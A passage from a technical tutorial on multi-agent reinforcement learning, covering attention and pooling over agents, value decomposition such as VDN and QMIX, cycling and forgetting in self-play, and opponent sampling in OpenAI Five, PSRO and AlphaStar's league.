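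Pooling avoids these problems by passing each car's numbers xⱼ through the same small network φ and combining the results:

$$z = \sum_j \phi(x_j)$$

The first layer of φ needs only 1,280 weights, however many cars there are. The computation grows in proportion to the number of cars, and their order doesn't affect the result. However, z has a fixed size, so it may lose detail when there are many cars. Averaging instead of summing can hide one dangerous car among 99 harmless ones. Taking the maximum preserves a warning signal from one car, but not the number of cars that triggered it.

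Attention lets the observing car weight the others by relevance. The network computes a query q from the car's own observation, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each other car's numbers:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here d is the length of the query. A car turning across traffic can learn to give nearly all its weight to oncoming cars. One player's computation grows in proportion to the number of other players. If all n players attend to each other, they make n(n − 1) comparisons, which is 9,900 for 100 players and 999,000 for 1,000. Pooling takes as much computation if each player describes the others relative to its own position, but players that use a common description can compute each φ(xⱼ) once and reuse it. Considering only the nearest few players also reduces the computation, and the Sable method uses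 an alternative to attention that requires less of it.

The same choice arises for centralised critics, which see every player's observations and actions during training and can help with stale data. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) note in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the larger input makes these critics harder to scale, and that a later design uses attention to reduce the problem.

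### Dividing up a team reward

When a team receives a single reward, it is hard to tell how much of it is due to each player. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways learning can then go wrong. A player may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, and so reinforce an unrelated action of its own. A player may also become "lazy". For example, if a football team has one good scorer and one poor one, the team does worse when the poor scorer shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

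Their method, VDN, treats the team's action value as a sum of individual values:

$$Q_{tot}(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

Here oᵢ is what player i has observed. Training proceeds as in ordinary Q-learning:

1. Each player's network estimates Qᵢ for the action that player took, and the program adds the estimates.
2. The program compares the total with a target, which is the team reward plus the discounted best total at the next step.
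3. It passes the error back through the sum to adjust every player's network.

Nobody has to design individual rewards. The sum also lets the players find the best joint action without searching through all the joint actions, by each choosing the action with its own highest Qᵢ. In two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than either independent learners or a single learner that controlled both players.

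A sum cannot express that one player's action matters more when a teammate is in position. QMIX replaces it with a more flexible function of the individual values, subject to a *monotonicity* condition:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Raising one player's value can then never lower the team's, so the players' individual best choices still form a best joint choice. In *QMIX* (2018), a mixing network computes f. Its weights come from a hypernetwork that takes the full state as input, and their absolute values are used so that none is negative. After training, the players need neither the state nor the mixing network. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues found that QMIX outperformed VDN and independent Q-learning on StarCraft battles, especially the harder ones.

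Both methods need a common reward. In a game between two teams, a trainer can use them within each team but not across opponents.

### A payoff table that QMIX cannot represent

In the following game, both players receive the payoff shown. They do best by choosing A together, but choosing A alone is costly.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
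| **Player 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

No monotonic function can fit the table, because player 1's preference between A and B depends on what player 2 does. If QMIX gives player 1's action A at least as high an individual value as B, monotonicity requires (A, B) to be worth at least as much as (B, B), but the true payoffs are −12 and 0. If QMIX gives A a lower value than B, (A, A) cannot be worth more than (B, A), but the true payoffs are 12 and −12.

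In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX on this game. It estimated the value of (A, A) as −12 and settled on actions that give a reward of 0. As long as the partner usually chooses B or C, A looks like the worst option, so the players rarely learn that A is good when both choose it.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, use the same table with 8 in place of 12. They blame QMIX's objective for weighting all joint actions equally, and prove that a low enough weight on the inferior ones leads to the right choice. However, equal weighting does not fully explain the failure on a table this small. A monotonic function that values (A, A) at 8 and everything else at −6 would pick the right action with a total squared error of 288, lower than the 400 of the fit they present as optimal. Their explanation does hold if each player has a fourth action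 that has the same payoffs as B and C.

Players can play well even when the learned values fit the game poorly. Fu and colleagues prove that VDN, QMIX and the more flexible QPLEX cannot represent a game in which players must choose different actions, because it has two equally good solutions. *Weighted QMIX* includes the mirror-image game, in which players must choose the same action. The best monotonic fit to that game assigns 1 to one winning pair of actions and 1/3 to the other three pairs, so the players win every time.

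More flexible methods can represent more games. In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020), QPLEX and another method, QTRAN, learned the version with 8 almost exactly. But Hu and colleagues found that both struggled on hard StarCraft tasks. Their own method drops the monotonicity condition. They proved that, in one-step games and under certain assumptions, learning with mostly greedy exploration moves away from solutions in which individual and joint choices disagree. The method learned the table above correctly and beat QMIX on three StarCraft and three football tasks. For those six tasks it also used a bonus for visiting new states and a different learning target, so dropping the condition may not account for the whole gain.

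### Replacing the neighbours by their average

Value decomposition does not help when hundreds of players have their own rewards. The *mean-field approximation* makes such problems manageable by replacing a player's neighbours with their average action. Suppose a player's value is the average of its interactions with N neighbours, and the same function g describes each interaction:

$$Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_j g(s, a_i, a_j) = g(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i), \qquad \bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j$$

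Each neighbour's action aⱼ is a one-hot vector, so āᵢ lists the fraction of neighbours taking each action. The second equality holds because g is linear in aⱼ, since it only picks out the entry for the chosen action. With 100 neighbours and five actions, the network takes in five fractions, although there are 5¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of actions. Since all players move at once, each must use the previous step's average or predict the current one.

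Averaging over neighbours works well when they are interchangeable, as in a dense crowd, but it discards information about who did what. If one of ten nearby cars goes, the average is the same whether that car is about to cross the player's path or is driving away behind it. Averaging separately by role or position restores some of this information, and attention can restore more but takes more computation. In *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, Geng, Pateria and colleagues make the related point that difficulty depends on how much the players rely on each other as well as on how many there are.

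A predicted average is also less reliable in a small group. If each neighbour goes with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the fraction that goes has a standard deviation of 0.05 with 100 neighbours but 0.25 with four.

Parameter sharing can make players more likely to crowd into the same choice. Christianos and colleagues note that mean-field reinforcement learning also uses one network for all players. If these players all see nearly the same average, they will tend to react in the same way. For example, drivers who see an empty side road may all turn into it at once.

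## How simultaneous learning goes in circles or forgets

Whether or not they share a network, several learners can train together for a long time without improving, and this can happen in three ways. The other players may have changed again by the time a learner has adapted to them. The learner may cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one, until training returns to where it began. Or it may forget how to beat old strategies because it no longer meets them. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, in *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, define this *catastrophic forgetting* as a drop in performance against policies the learner used to do better against.

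Cycling results from the structure of the game, whereas a learner that forgets has lost a skill it could have kept. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a policy's expected scores against rock, paper and scissors always add to zero, so a learner that improves against one must get worse against at least one of the others. In chess, a single policy can have good replies to two different openings, so if training on one opening erases the reply to the other, the loss comes from the learner rather than the rules of the game.

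### Rock-paper-scissors by repeated best response

Suppose a trainer repeatedly replaces a rock-paper-scissors policy with the best response to it. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. After 300 replacements, an opponent who knows the policy can still beat it every time, just as at the start. A log of only the games between each version and its predecessor would look like perfect progress, because the newer version wins every game.

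Starting near the equilibrium doesn't help. If a policy plays rock 34% of the time and the other two moves 33% each, paper earns 0.01 per game against it and is the best response, so the next version plays only paper.

### Small gradient steps

Switching completely to the best response is an extreme update. The simplest test of whether smaller steps would settle down is a game in which one player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the first pays the second xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. This is the coin game matching pennies with the payment scaled by a constant. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, and the first pays 1 when the coins match and receives 1 when they don't, the expected payment is 4xy.

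If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far away. One trip around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps and ends 1.37 times as far out. With η = 0.01, a trip takes about 628 steps and ends 1.03 times as far out, so smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent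 for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous steps of any fixed size also diverge in the many-variable version of this game. In matching pennies itself, the probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral runs into that boundary.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x. The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. Ordinary gradient steps move the players outwards because each step follows a straight line tangent to the circle.

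The order of the updates also matters. If the second player waits for the first and responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium on an ellipse without reaching it. Their average position does converge to the equilibrium, which is one reason trainers average policies. Penalties on extreme policies can also turn the spiral inwards.

### Shapley's game

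A player can avoid chasing an opponent's latest move by responding to the opponent's whole history of moves. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes *fictitious play*, in which each player assumes that the other chooses moves at random with the same frequencies as in the past, and plays a best response to that. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average payoffs under fictitious play converge to the game's value in any two-player zero-sum game, including ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

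In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a small change to the payoffs that keeps fictitious play from converging. With suitable labels for the moves, his game is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. The table shows player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: paper** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
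| **Player 1: scissors** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time. Suppose player 1 starts with rock and player 2 with scissors. Player 1 keeps winning until rock is common enough in its history for player 2 to switch to paper. Player 2 then wins until player 1 switches to scissors. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) gives the full cycle, with player 1's move first: rock–scissors, rock–paper, scissors–paper, scissors–rock, paper–rock, paper–scissors, and back to rock–scissors.

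Each run lasts longer than the one before because the losing player has more history to outweigh. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, confirmed by simulation that the lengths grow exponentially. Each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so by the time it ends, it makes up about a third of all the rounds so far. The overall frequencies therefore keep oscillating around the equilibrium, "keeping a finite distance away", as Shapley describes in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*.

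Convergence of the frequencies is a poor measure of success in this game, because the players can earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium. Someone wins every round of the cycle, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at equilibrium, where a third of games are ties. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* finds that the frequencies do converge if both players start with the same move. If they also break ties between best responses in the same way, however, they copy each other forever and earn nothing.

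### No rule works in every game

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learning rule can always find an equilibrium, under a strict definition of convergence. The result covers any rule that moves the players smoothly from their current mixed strategies to the next ones. In one particular game, no such rule can have exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour.

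The game is another variant of rock-paper-scissors, and its equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop in the space of strategies. Roughly speaking, if a rule drew every starting point onto the loop, the loop would have to have the same topological shape as the whole space. The loop has a hole and the space doesn't, so no rule can draw every starting point onto it. The result also covers approximate equilibria. For a family of nearby games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no rule converges in the same strict sense, even if the trainer accepts strategies from which a player could gain up to about 0.09 by switching.

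The theorem covers only learning rules with no randomness and no memory, whereas self-play samples its games at random and often stores past policies or data. Milionis and colleagues note that some random rules converge to approximate equilibria almost surely. The original game also depends on an exact coincidence among its payoffs that almost no games have.

For two-player games without such coincidences, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe two families of rules that do converge. The simpler one picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it. But to take even one step, the players must already know where the equilibrium is, which is the hard problem they were trying to solve by learning. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has this defect, in the sense that if its steps were quick to compute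 in every game, there would be a fast method for all PPAD problems. They proved versions of this for their own two families, but the general conjecture remains open. If it is true, the obstacle in ordinary games is that the right direction exists but is hard to compute.

### Cycles among three or more players

Fictitious play converges in every two-player game where each player has two actions, but James Jordan showed in 1993 that it can cycle with three such players. In Jordan's game, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1.

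If all three show heads, only player 3 is dissatisfied and switches to tails. Player 2 then switches to match player 3, and player 1 switches to match player 2. Now all show tails, player 3 is dissatisfied again, and three more switches in the same order bring everyone back to heads. The cycle has six steps, and two of the three players are satisfied at each step. At the equilibrium, where everyone tosses a fair coin, each player is satisfied only half the time.

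Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, determine which cycles are stable in games with any number of players. A cycle is stable if play that starts near it ends up following it. They draw a graph with a node for every combination of actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching actions. A cycle with no arrows leading out of it, as in Jordan's and Shapley's games, is stable whatever the exact payoffs. For other cycles, they give a polynomial-time test of stability. The same cycles are stable under a continuous version of fictitious play and under replicator dynamics, a smoother rule in which actions that earn more than average gradually become more likely.

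The length of the cycle affects what a trainer can do about it. If fictitious play follows a stable cycle of four steps, the average of play still converges to an equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou's results imply that, for any number of players, the average does not converge to an equilibrium when the cycle is longer.

More players do not always mean more cycling, however. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players with few actions each, a simple rule reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomises, in all but an exponentially small share of the games that have one. This result describes typical payoff tables, and a game designed to be competitive may well be an exception.

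### Splitting results into a ranking and a cycle

Most games are partly a test of strength and partly like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved (*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, 2019) that results in any symmetric two-player zero-sum game split into a *transitive* part and a *cyclic* part. In the transitive part, every policy has a rating, and results depend only on the difference in ratings. In the cyclic part, every policy's wins and losses cancel out.

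Take three invented checkpoints from one training run. The second beats the first in 90% of games, the third beats the second in 90%, but the third beats the first in only 40%. The matrix on the left shows each row's win rate against each column, in percentage points above or below 50:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -40 & 10 \\ 40 & 0 & -40 \\ -10 & 40 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -10 & -20 \\ 10 & 0 & -10 \\ 20 & 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -30 & 30 \\ 30 & 0 & -30 \\ -30 & 30 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

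A checkpoint's rating is the average of its row, which gives −10, 0 and 10. The differences between ratings form the transitive matrix, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The checkpoints improved somewhat in this run, but the cycle is large enough that the newest loses to the oldest. A single score per player, such as an Elo rating, leaves out the cyclic part.

Self-play relies on the transitive part. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, it assumes that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. The split also depends on which policies are in the table. With only rock and paper, the results look like a clear ranking, so a cycle among checkpoints can go unnoticed if one of its members is missing.

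### Where the cycles are largest

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for overall strength and width for the amount of cycling. There are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many mediocre styles that beat some rivals and lose to others.

They also proved that enormous cycles exist. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then win or lose according to any chosen table of results. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would follow these strategies, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into these cycles.

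The experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues are more relevant. They created about 1,000 players per game by varying the depth and random seed of search programs, including some that tried to lose. They computed the equilibrium mixture over all the players, set aside those that appeared in it as one cluster, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster means that many players of similar strength beat one another in circles. In nine real games, the largest clusters were among players of middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 records from an online platform for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both results might partly reflect how many middling players were sampled, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may not be uniform.

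They then simulated learning in these games. A simple learner kept a fixed number of policies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available policy that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled in every real game. Groups above a critical size, which differed between games, almost always reached the strongest policies. This result supports training against a pool of opponents. In the artificial *disc game*, where policies are points on a disc and each beats those up to half a turn ahead of it, no group size prevented cycling.

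If the spinning-top picture is right, a learner that starts from human data skips much of the wide middle and needs less protection against cycles. But Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it does not show what shape a seven-player game would have.

### Cycles in trained networks

To test whether neural networks cycle in practice, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained PPO agents on ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, in which agents remembered the last three rounds. Memory makes skill possible, because an agent that has just seen its opponent play rock three times can guess that paper is a good choice. They saved 100 checkpoints from each run of 12,800 matches and played the checkpoints against one another.

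| Opponents during training | How checkpoints did against older ones |
|---|---|
| The latest copy | Wins and losses alternated |
| All past copies, recent ones more often | Wins and losses alternated |
| The later half of past copies, equally often | Beat those copies, but lost to ones just outside that half |
| All past copies, equally often | Beat most of them |
| An equilibrium mixture of past copies | Later checkpoints lost to numbers 20–26, and increasingly so |

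The third row looks like forgetting, since the agents lost to opponents soon after they stopped training against them. Sampling opponents equally from the whole history worked best by this measure, but it makes the learning problem non-stationary in a new way because the pool of opponents keeps growing.

When Hernandez and colleagues compared sets of checkpoints instead of single ones, self-play against the latest copy did at least as well as the alternatives. They suggest that this method had quickly cycled through rock, paper and scissors, and that a mixture of those three can imitate almost any policy in this game. A cycling run may therefore produce a useful set of policies even if the last one is poor.

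They show one run per method, which they call representative, and warn that the results may not extend to more players or to general-sum games.

Something similar happens to language models over a few long rounds of self-play. In R-Zero, a "Challenger" model writes maths questions and a "Solver" model learns to answer them, and the two take turns to train. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's answers agree about half the time, and it is reduced for similar questions within a batch, but nothing stops the Challenger from returning to questions from earlier rounds. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used another language model to compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and found that the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on seven maths benchmarks peaked at 49.1 in the third round and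 fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the 42.6 it had before self-play. An eight-billion-parameter model declined much less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

Li and colleagues call this cycling between modes. They give good evidence of repetition, but don't show that each new set of questions defeats the Solver that mastered the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Solver also learns from its own majority answers, so accumulated mistakes could explain some of the decline. Their alternative penalises new questions that resemble any earlier ones, judging resemblance by solution method instead of wording, and mixes old questions into the Solver's training. It kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6 with the smaller model, compared with 49.9 without the penalty for resembling earlier questions and 51.2 without the old questions in training. Replay is relatively safe here because the correct answer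 to a maths question does not change when the Challenger does.

### What a training log shows

The win rate in self-play is the most obvious measure to watch, but it is almost uninformative because a policy that plays a symmetric game against its own copy wins half the time whether it is improving, cycling or forgetting. A table of results from matches between checkpoints is much more informative. If training is going well, each checkpoint beats all earlier ones.

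| Failure | Against the previous checkpoint | Against older checkpoints | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target never caught | Small or erratic gains | No lasting improvement | Returns rise quickly if the trainer freezes the opponents |
| Cycling | Mostly wins | Wins and losses alternate at intervals | The same actions become common, fade and return |
| Forgetting | Mostly wins | Losses to a block of old checkpoints that it or its predecessors used to beat | The losses often begin after those checkpoints leave the training pool |

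Cycling and forgetting can look alike in a short log. To tell them apart, researchers can train the latest policy against a mixture of the old opponents it loses to and the recent ones it beats. If it learns to beat both, it had probably forgotten how to beat the old ones. If it improves against the old opponents only by losing more often to the recent ones, the game itself is probably cyclic, although a network that is too small could produce the same result.

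Filling such a table for 100 checkpoints takes 4,950 pairings, or 148,500 matches at the 30 per pairing that Hernandez and colleagues used. That is more than ten times as many matches as in the training run itself. With 30 matches, a win rate near 50% still has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so only patterns across many checkpoints mean much. Using every tenth checkpoint cuts the pairings to 45 but can miss a cycle shorter than the gap between the sampled checkpoints.

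## Choosing opponents from past copies and from a league

The checkpoints used to detect cycling and forgetting can also help prevent them. If old copies keep appearing as opponents, an agent that has forgotten how to beat them loses reward until it relearns how. The trainer has to decide which copies to use and how often.

Most methods repeat these steps:

1. The training program saves a frozen copy of the learner, either at fixed intervals or when the learner passes a test, and adds it to a pool.
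2. It estimates the learner's win rate against each copy.
3. It converts the win rates into sampling probabilities.
4. It draws an opponent from the pool for each game and runs the game.
5. It updates the learner from those games and leaves the frozen copies as they are.

The simplest sampling rules ignore past results, so they don't need win rates.

### Rules for sampling past copies

Zhang and colleagues describe the usual rules for choosing opponents from past copies. *Latest-copy* sampling always chooses the newest copy, so the learner may never meet an old strategy again. *Uniform* sampling, also called fictitious self-play, chooses each of k copies with probability 1/k. This protects against forgetting, but once there are 100 copies, the newest appears in only 1% of games.

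*Recent-window* sampling is a compromise that leaves out some of the early history, and a setting δ between 0 and 1 controls how much. With 100 copies and δ at 0.5, the program chooses among copies 50 to 100 with equal probability. Setting δ to 0 gives uniform sampling, and setting it to 1 leaves only the latest copy. In Hernandez and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors matches, agents trained with a window lost to copies just outside it.

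Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced *prioritised* sampling because uniform sampling wastes many games on copies that the learner almost always beats. If the learner's win rate against copy j is xⱼ, the program chooses that copy with probability

$$p_j = \frac{f(x_j)}{\sum_l f(x_l)}$$

The function f sets the priorities. The learner faces the hardest opponents most often when f(x) = (1 − x)², and opponents near its own level most often when f(x) = x(1 − x).

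Suppose the pool has three copies, and the learner's win rates x against them are 90%, 50% and 20%. The weights (1 − x)² are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives the probabilities of choosing each copy, which are about 1%, 28% and 71%. The weights x(1 − x) are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which sum to 0.50 and give probabilities of 18%, 50% and 32%.

| Learner's win rate against the copy | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
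|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |
| Learner's average win rate in training | 53% | 29% | 48% |

By default, Vinyals and colleagues weight each opponent by a power of (1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate against it, because this comes closer to preparing for the worst case. Suppose the learner beats 899 of 900 copies in 90% of games and always loses to the last one. Uniform sampling chooses that copy once in 900 games, and learning to beat it as often as the others would raise the average win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Weighting by (1 − x)² chooses it in 10% of games. For agents that are struggling, Vinyals and colleagues switch to x(1 − x), because a learner gains little from losing nearly every game.

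Both priority functions give zero weight to a copy that the learner appears to beat every time, which is risky when the estimate comes from a few games. A learner with a true win rate of 70% has a 17% chance of winning its first five games against a copy. The program would then never choose that copy again, and would not detect it if the learner later forgot how to beat it. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing 10% of opponents uniformly. Another solution is to run separate evaluation games, which take extra computation but do not affect what the learner practises.

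### OpenAI Five: 80% present, 20% past

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, was an early large-scale example of mixing current and past opponents. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) had it play 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. They included the past versions to prevent forgetting, which they call "strategy collapse".

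OpenAI Five did not need a table of win rates. Each of the N past copies had a quality score qᵢ, and the program chose copy i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. If the past copy won, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how rarely some copies play. The program chooses copy i with probability pᵢ, and the copy loses with probability xᵢ when chosen, so its score falls by an average of 0.01xᵢ/N per game against the pool, however often the program currently chooses it. The scores of copies that the agent beats easily therefore fall faster than those of difficult copies, and the program comes to choose the easy ones less often. Every ten iterations, the program added the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest already there.

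Berner and colleagues found that old copies received very low scores while the agent was improving quickly. When progress slowed, the agent played a much wider range of past opponents. So the rule adjusted the effective length of the history without a setting like δ. But scores never rise, so a copy that becomes hard to beat again regains its share only as the scores of other copies fall.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That includes 3,140 games it won because the human players abandoned them. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. Berner and colleagues did not test how much the past opponents contributed to these results, so the 80–20 split is a reasonable starting point but has not been shown to be optimal.

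### Policy-space response oracles

The rules so far choose opponents by age or difficulty. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) instead choose them by solving a game whose moves are the saved policies themselves. Researchers call this a *meta-game*. In the basic version for two players, the program does the following:

1. It plays the saved policies against one another and records the average payoffs in a table.
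2. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the table, which gives each policy a probability.
3. It trains a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, until the new policy is close to a best response.
4. It adds the new policy to the table and repeats the process, or stops if the new policy gains nothing against the mixture.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with rock-paper-scissors. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, starting with a policy that always plays rock leads to these rounds:

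| Round | Saved policies | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Gain from the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Any move | 0 |

PSRO's first three policies are the same ones a trainer would get by repeatedly replacing a policy with the best response to it. That trainer would cycle through them forever, but PSRO avoids this because it keeps the old policies. By the third round, its table contains the whole cycle, and the table's equilibrium is the equilibrium of the full game.

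Uniform sampling takes longer to find scissors. Against an even mixture of rock and paper, paper averages 0.5 per game and scissors averages 0, so the next policy to join the pool is a second copy of paper. Scissors doesn't do as well as paper until the following round.

In two-player zero-sum games small enough for a payoff table, the older *double oracle* method reaches a Nash equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact. PSRO extends this method to larger games by using reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses. The result is a mixture of policies, so the trainer has to keep every policy with positive probability and draw one at the start of each game. Deploying only the newest policy would remove the mixture's protection against exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each of the three saved policies loses every game to one of the others.

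PSRO has two further drawbacks. A trainer with a limited budget must stop each best response early, which puts partly trained policies into the table. Each new policy may also have to relearn basic skills, such as how to move and aim, before it can learn about its opponents.

The main variants that Zhang and colleagues list address different parts of the procedure:

- Pipeline PSRO trains several policies in parallel, while Efficient PSRO avoids simulating the whole meta-game.
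- Extensive-Form Double Oracle lets the mixture change at every decision point, instead of committing to one policy for a whole game.
- Anytime PSRO and Self-Play PSRO try to add policies that are themselves hard to exploit.
- Diverse PSRO rewards new policies for differing from those already in the pool.
- Neural Population Learning (NeuPL) uses a single network for all the policies. The network takes the opponent mixture as an input, so skills learned against one mixture can carry over to others, and all the policies keep training.

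### AlphaStar's league

A *league* is a maintained pool of different policies that supplies opponents for training. The best-known league was used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the two-player strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's top division, according to DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019). A StarCraft II player controls one of three "races", each with different units and buildings, so Vinyals and colleagues trained agents for all three.

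| Role | Number of agents | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% prioritised from all past players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | At fixed intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past copies when it needs easier practice | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
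| League exploiter | 6 | Prioritised from all past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time |

The main agents are the ones meant for use after training. If there are no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters, the remaining 15% of their games are ordinary self-play.

A main exploiter needs to beat only the current main agents, so it may learn a surprise attack that works against them but would fail against most opponents. Once its copy joins the league, the main agents lose to it, and prioritised sampling makes it a frequent opponent until they learn a defence. The main exploiter then returns to its starting policy and looks for another weakness. League exploiters similarly find strategies that no player in the league can beat.

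Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. They gave the main agents Elo ratings by playing them against a fixed set of test agents. They also used relative population performance to judge how hard each league as a whole was to exploit.

| Agents in the league | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
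| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The first and last rows differ by 284 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 84% of games. Population performance improves even more strikingly. Exploiters search for strategies that the main agent has never tried, which a pool of its past copies does not contain.

In a second comparison, all the leagues had only main agents but used different rules for choosing opponents. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

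| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half current agent, half prioritised | 1,540 | About 70% |
| Current agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Prioritised only | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Uniform from all past players | 1,143 | About 70% |

Playing only against the current agent gave almost the same Elo as the mixture but caused much more forgetting. Playing only against past copies prevented forgetting but lowered Elo by several hundred points. The mixture kept most of both advantages, which is good evidence for including the current agent among the opponents.

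The full league showed few signs of cycling. When Vinyals and colleagues computed an equilibrium over all the players at different stages of training, it gave old players little weight. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but the matches used anonymous accounts, so they did not test whether people could find and repeatedly exploit a weakness. Human data also contributed to the agents' performance. Every agent started by imitating human games and received a penalty for straying from human play, and Vinyals and colleagues considered this data critical.

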